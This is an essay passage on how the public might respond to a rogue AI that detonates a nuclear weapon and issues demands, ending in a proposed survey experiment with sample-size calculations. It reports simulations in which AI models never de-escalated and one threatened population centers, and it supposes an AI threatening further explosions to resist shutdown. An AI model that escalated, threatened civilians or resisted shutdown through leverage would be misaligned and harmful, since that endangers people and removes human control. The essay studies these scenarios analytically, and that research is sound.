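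There is no direct evidence on whether giving in to a machine would feel less humiliating. In a 2015 poll cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, 60% of respondents said they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one. That preference may reflect fear more than pride.

People have some reasons to trust a hostile state to keep a bargain. It may want to make other bargains later, it has things to lose, and other countries can pressure it. They would know much less about an AI. The AI agents in the RAND exercises had no known motives and did not communicate, and participants wanted to understand their psychology better before trying to talk to them. An AI's demands would reveal something about what it wants, but people could reasonably suspect that it was lying. Granting some demands, such as those for more computing power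 or control of a power grid, would also make the AI more dangerous and help it to make further demands.

News about AI would probably add to the distrust. In 2026, Kenneth Payne reported on simulated crises in which AI models made the decisions. According to Nukewatch's *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, no model chose any of the eight options for de-escalation, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. One model threatened to attack its opponents' "population centers" unless they stopped all operations immediately. An expert quoted by Common Dreams suggested that AI models may not understand "stakes" as humans do. Nobody could die in these simulations, so they are weak evidence of what an AI would do with a real weapon, and they do not show whether an AI would keep a promise. They matter here mainly because people who had heard about them might expect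 the worst.

Some people might trust a machine more than a human enemy because they think computers follow rules. The automated system in the Estonia scenario would have been predictable in that sense, but respondents worried about mistakes, with good reason. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and nuclear war may have been avoided only because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A respondent who imagines an AI attacker as a faulty program could therefore answer very differently from one who imagines a scheming enemy.

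### Shutting it down

Many people would probably want to shut the AI down rather than bomb anything or give in. In all four RAND exercises, participants wanted to shut down compromised machines and disconnect critical infrastructure, but doubted the government could do it. Some thought robots and vehicles would need physical switches, since an AI could interfere with shutdown commands sent over a network.

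In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control of an AI is "extremely costly" from cases in which it is "impossible". The options for a worldwide response all look damaging. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, examined three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: shutting down the global internet, releasing a specialized AI to fight the rogue one, and disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Each has serious limitations. The pulse would come from a nuclear explosion, so a public that rejected nuclear retaliation might have to decide whether to accept one to stop an AI. Nobody appears to have surveyed people about this, and their objections to nuclear weapons might not apply in the same way.

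Polls show that Americans want limits on AI, which makes it likely that they would favor shutting down one that had attacked them:

- A 2026 Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, asked about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligent programs permanently. It had the support of 68%, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.
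- In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative on offer.
- A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that the technology was safe.

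These polls were about policy before a disaster, when a pause would do most respondents little harm. The pollsters did not ask how afraid people were, or whether they would accept weeks without the internet, bank payments or reliable electricity. Participants in the RAND exercises were unsure how much damage their emergency measures would do. Support for shutting down the AI would probably fall once people learned how much harm it would do, much as support for nuclear strikes fell when Koch and Wells described the injuries.

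The AI could also threaten to explode another weapon if anyone tried to shut it down. People would then have to weigh the same risk of further strikes as if they refused its demands. In the formula, a good chance of shutting the AI down would raise *w*, because success would end both the threat and the demand. If people expected the attempt to fail and provoke another explosion, *C* would rise instead.

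The evidence suggests that nuclear retaliation against the AI is unlikely to get broad support, because there would be so few targets. Large concessions would probably also be unpopular, because people would have little reason to trust the AI. Most people would probably favor trying to regain control by other means, though a small demand with a short deadline could still persuade many of them to give in. These are inferences that an experiment could prove wrong.

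### The missing experiment

A researcher could test these predictions with one story in eight versions, varying three details independently:

- **Attacker:** an AI that no government controls, or a hostile state
- **Place:** empty sea, or a city
- **Demand:** small (close one radar station), or large (disband the armed forces)

The size of the explosion, the number of weapons left and the deadline would be the same in every version. Intelligence agencies would confirm who was responsible, as they did in the Estonia scenario, because many respondents who read about the AI would otherwise suspect a state.

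The word "AI" could still lead respondents to assume other things about the attacker, such as that it is cleverer than a government, that it has copies everywhere or that nobody can bomb it. The researcher could ask about these assumptions afterwards and, in a follow-up, vary whether the AI runs in one known building or on computers around the world. Another version could describe a state with an automated launch system. Comparing it with the AI version would help separate the effect of a machine making the decision from the effect of nobody being in charge of the machine.

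Respondents should first say in their own words what their government should do, since Carpenter and Montgomery found that many people reject the options researchers give them. They would then choose from a list: grant the demand, offer part of it, refuse and wait, disable the attacker's computer systems, attack with conventional weapons, or attack with nuclear weapons. The list would have to state how disabling the computers would harm ordinary people. A separate question should ask whether they would approve of a leader who gave in.

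The survey should also measure the beliefs on which the two arguments depend, above all how likely respondents think another explosion is if the government refuses and if it gives in. To measure blame, the researcher could adapt a method from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants read about harm involving an AI and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. The list would also need to include the government that lost the weapon.

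Researchers might get an answer fastest by adding an AI attacker to the experiment on concession and retaliation that Sukin and Seitz described at the University of Oxford.

### How many people it would take

Suppose that 50% of people would refuse a demand from a state and 40% would refuse the same demand from an AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 95% level, each group needs

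*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

people, or 770 in total. The 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection.

Testing whether one effect is bigger than another takes many more people than detecting a single effect. For instance, an AI attacker might lower refusal by 10 points after an explosion at sea but make no difference after the destruction of a city. The difference between those two effects is also 10 points, but calculating it takes four group averages instead of two, which doubles the variance. Each of the four groups then needs twice as many people, about 770, for a total of about 3,080, four times as many as before.

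The researcher could divide those 3,080 people among the eight versions, with 385 reading each one. To compare the effect of an AI attacker at sea with its effect over a city, the researcher would combine the small-demand and large-demand versions. Testing whether the difference between those effects depends on the size of the demand would take four times as many people, about 12,300. Detecting a difference of 5 points between two effects, instead of 10, would also take that many.

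This rules out running the full experiment on members of the House of Commons. Fewer people would be needed if each read more than one version. Research cited by Schwartz and Horowitz found that this makes standard errors 20% to 58% smaller, which would cut the sample to between 18% and 64% of its original size. But someone who has just read about a Russian ultimatum would judge an AI's ultimatum by comparison, and nobody would have that comparison in a real crisis. For the public it would be better to give each person one version, which would take 3,080 people, only slightly more than took part in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*.
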